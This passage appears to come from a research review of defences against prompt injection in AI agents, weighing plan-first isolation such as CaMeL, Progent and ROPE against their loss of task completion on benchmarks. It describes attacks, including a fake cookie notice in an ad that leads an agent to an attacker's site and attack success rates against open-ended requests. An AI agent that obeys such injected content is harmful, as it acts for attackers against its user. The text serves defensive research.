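- "Pay the bill in this file" fixes the action but leaves the amount and the payee to the file.
- "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" at a given web address leaves the action itself open.

A plan-first agent can handle the bill by passing the amount and payee from the file to the payment tool, if its policies allow it. But it can't write a complete plan for a to-do list it hasn't read. This limitation matters much more for some jobs than others. By Costa and colleagues' count, the right sequence of actions depends on untrusted data in about 43 per cent of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5 per cent of its office tasks.

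Better models can reduce the loss, but it may still be large. GPT-4.1 completed fewer than half as many MultiAgentDojo tasks with CaMeL in each agent as without it, whereas Fable 5 lost about 7 percentage points on the tasks it attempted. But on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 fell from 88.4 to 67.0 per cent, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 87.5 to 82.1. Most of the failures happened because the task turned out, partway through, to need a step that wasn't in the agent's plan, and a stronger model can predict only some of those steps.

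Foerster and colleagues reply that many tasks depend less on the data than they seem to. Their planner writes a program with branches for whatever might appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. This shows that planning ahead is possible even in a setting that seemed to rule it out, but a user who runs a task only once would notice the lower success rate.

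Attackers can also exploit the branches in a plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's website. The attacker had only chosen among actions that the planner had already written. The researchers tried two kinds of cross-check and found ways past both.

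Other systems from the same line of research give up some certainty to be more useful. Progent restricts an agent to tools that fit the user's request and updates the restriction as the work goes on. ROPE, from August 2026, allows a sensitive value only if it can trace that value back to the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, each reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Their adaptive attacks still succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time against Progent on GPT-4o mini. Ma and several of the same colleagues also built ROPE, so an independent test of it would be welcome.

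Some of the tasks counted as losses in the objection also can't be done safely in the form the user gave them. An agent told to do whatever a web page says can't distinguish an attack from the task. With no defence, the standard attack made GPT-4o mini carry out the attacker's action in 87.5 per cent of tests on such open-ended requests, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for the other two kinds of request. Filters also did worst on open-ended requests, because the attacker's text can look like one more instruction in the task.

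More precise labels would let agents complete some of these tasks. Costa and colleagues treated the body of every email as untrusted, but they note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. An agent asked to find a password-reset link could then accept only links from the right company. If the software can verify that only the user can edit a to-do list, the agent can act on the list with the user's full rights. If coworkers can edit it too, the user has to confirm any items that need more authority than those coworkers have.
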